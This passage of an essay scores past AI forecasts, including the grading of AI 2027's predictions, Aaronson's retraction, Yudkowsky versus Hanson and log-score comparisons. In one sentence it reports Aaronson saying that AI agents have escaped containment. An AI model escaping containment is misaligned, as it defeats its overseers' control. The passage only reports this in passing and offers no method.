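*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) instead predicted progress that was too fast, at least at first. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, though most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. They revised the figure to nearer 75% in July 2026, and Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90% in August.

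The scenario was published in April 2025, and its takeoff ends about 33 months later, in December 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 51 months, until mid-2029. At 75%, it would take 44 months, until the end of 2028. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028, so a pace of 75% would mean the scenario was too fast but his median was about right.

The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as the 2025 model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as the graph published with the model showed. The graph contained an error, but the lower figure seems fairer because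 readers saw the graph.

Lifland and Kokotajlo got their headline figure of 58–66% by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, so the choice of average affects the result as much as the data that arrived by July. They graded their own work, but they published every prediction and its outcome for others to check.

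In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI's speedup of AI progress was five months ahead of the scenario. This comparison covers only one quantity and relies on METR's disputed estimate of AI's share. If the estimate is right, Kokotajlo's August forecast, which gave a speedup that large less than a 4% chance, lost at least 4.6 bits under logarithmic scoring. That forecast would then have been too slow, although the group had been grading its earlier scenario as too fast. Mowshowitz thinks many of the revisions that followed METR's assessment were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months.

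### Aaronson's retraction

Aaronson conceded in December 2023 that he had been wrong, after people on Twitter mocked his half of the 2009 conversation. He wrote in *On being wrong about AI* that he should have taken more seriously the prospect that AI would start to transform civilization within a decade, not just eventually.

In his defense, Aaronson said that hardly anyone had foreseen that neural networks would keep getting better as researchers made them bigger. Most AI experts hadn't, and Yudkowsky had expected somebody to make a revolutionary discovery. Kurzweil had come closer, but his other predictions were so absurdly precise that Aaronson couldn't believe his method was sound. Even with hindsight, Aaronson knew of no principle that should have led him to predict the result. He had come near the idea in 2014, when he wondered why nobody was training a chatbot on all the text on the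 internet, but he assumed that the experts had a good reason.

Some of those experts supported him in the comments. Misha Belkin, a machine learning theorist, recalled that in 2010 the theory suggested such progress should be impossible with any methods in the foreseeable future, and that new methods could have taken 100 or even 1,000 years. Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, said he increasingly trusted Kurzweil's predictions over his own because Kurzweil had the better record, even though some of those predictions seemed to rest on little more than extending curves.

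This is a good defense of not having predicted language models, but it doesn't justify "a few thousand years", and Aaronson largely agreed. He had thought he was being radically uncertain, but he had placed the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change. He learned that one must never use "radical ignorance as an excuse" for assuming that everything will stay basically the same. He added that most of the world made this mistake about COVID in early 2020.

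The physicist Mark Srednicki was unpersuaded, writing in the same comments that he had seen nothing to suggest that even human-level AI was close. As a benchmark, he proposed that AI find the elementary proof of the prime number theorem, given only the elementary facts the proof needs. Less than three years later, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a much deeper result, though that isn't quite the test he set.

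Aaronson's next recorded forecast went better. In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, he mentions a $100 bet with the computer scientist Ernie Davis that AI would win olympiad gold by 2026, which it did in July 2025. Based on the success of neural networks, he had also predicted more broadly that AI of the current kind would within years match the best people at any contest with objective rules and enough examples to learn from.

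Aaronson (2026) went much further in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, writing in September that the singularity (the point at which AI begins to transform the world beyond recognition) had already started but was "wildly unevenly distributed". He still unloaded his own dishwasher, but he didn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again. He recalled that twenty years earlier, skeptics like him had said the time to panic would be when AI agents escaped containment and solved Millennium Prize problems. Both had now happened, so he thought he had to accept the conclusion to be consistent. His 2009 forecast that there would be plenty of warning has therefore held up better than the date he gave.

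In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recounts that someone at dinner on November 19 asked him whether AI would need several more years to prove the hypothesis. He advised against being sure of such things, and woke the next morning to news of the proof. Five days after that, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that for the first time he felt a proof that P ≠ NP was "not far". P versus NP had been his example of a question so far out of reach that he didn't work on it. He hoped that the singularity would be "merely" one for hard mathematics. None of these remarks includes a date for human-level AI, and the last leaves open the possibility that it won't follow soon.

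### Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky made bad early forecasts too. Longterm Wiki's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* lists several, including a singularity by 2021 and advanced nanotechnology well before now. By the time of his debate with Hanson he was much vaguer, saying "I don't know which decade and you don't know either". His range of one to ten decades reflected that uncertainty, and it is hard to get wrong because it runs to 2109.

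His claims about how AI would develop are easier to check. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores them by whose readers would have been more surprised by the following 15 years. Yudkowsky did better on two of them. Hanson thought Cyc, a vast database of facts entered by hand, was a promising route to AI, while Yudkowsky gave it almost no chance. Yudkowsky also expected AI to arrive before brain emulation, and brain emulation looks as distant now as it did in 2008.

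He did worse at predicting what would drive progress. He thought that about ten deep insights, or perhaps just one or two, separated the AI of the time from human-level AI, and that algorithms would matter far more than computing power. The following years brought many small improvements, and training runs doubled in size every six months from 2012 to 2020. Hanson had said that AI successes come when cheaper hardware lets people apply old methods more vigorously, which describes those years fairly well.

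The evidence is mixed on whether AI needs human knowledge. Yudkowsky thought an AI with the right design could do without most of what people have learned, and in 2017 AlphaGo Zero seemed to confirm this by mastering Go without studying any human games. But language models, which are far more general, depend on an enormous amount of human writing. Yudkowsky has also said that he argued in the debate for something like GPT-3, a simple system that works across many fields. The reviewer searched the text for this argument and didn't find it.

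The review puts Hanson slightly ahead overall. Commenters disputed some of the scoring. One thought Yudkowsky clearly did better on short timelines and very general AI, and Hanson on the importance of computing power, large investments and companies that sell their product to the world. Hanson's later forecast of two to four centuries supports giving Yudkowsky the point on timelines.

Yudkowsky also forecast more accurately than Christiano whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. He put the chance at 16% or more, and Christiano put it at 8%. AI did reach that level, so Yudkowsky's logarithmic score was better by at least one bit. The result slightly favors his expectation of abrupt progress, though he too had thought gold unlikely by that date.

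He has tended to avoid dates since then, and a forecast without a date can't be scored on timing. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat the timing of superintelligence as hard to predict and its outcome as easy to predict.

### Scores that have to wait

Aaronson's "few thousand years" hasn't been proved wrong yet, because human-level AI isn't here. Short forecasts fail as soon as their date passes without it, whereas a forecast of millennia can fail only if it arrives early. How badly Aaronson's would fail also depends on the chance he left open in 2009 of a superintelligence within 20 years. He never gave a probability, which could have been 5% or 0.1%. If human-level AI arrives by 2029, his log score would differ by 5.6 bits between those two values. Yudkowsky's range is no easier to score, because it also came without a probability.

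Newer forecasts are precise enough to be checked sooner. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%. Ege Erdil, who expects full automation around 2040, puts it at about 20%. If it happens, Erdil loses 2.3 bits and Kokotajlo at most one. If it doesn't, Erdil loses 0.3 and Kokotajlo at least one. Either result would be only limited evidence about whose view is right. Taking Kokotajlo's figure as 50%, an observer who had trusted both equally should end up 71% in favor of Kokotajlo's view if the explosion happens and 62% in favor of Erdil's if it doesn't. Erdil's predictions for 2027 can be checked earlier. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the main online store for computer games, and robots that fold laundry at roughly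 human speed.

In 2023 a reader told Aaronson that he had been "wrong for the right reasons" and Yudkowsky right for the wrong ones. The logarithmic score doesn't depend on reasons, so if human-level AI arrives soon, Yudkowsky should get full credit for the date. But reasons matter when deciding how far to trust a person's next forecast. Yudkowsky had two reasons for keeping early dates open. The first was that somebody might find a key idea, and so far nobody has found one of the kind he meant. The second was that a problem can seem very hard without that being evidence that its solution is far off, and this has held up well. His forecast of a sudden takeoff in one place depends mostly on the first reason, so getting the date right would do little to support it. Aaronson's idea of a million little keys was closer to what happened, but he never asked how fast a rich industry could find them.
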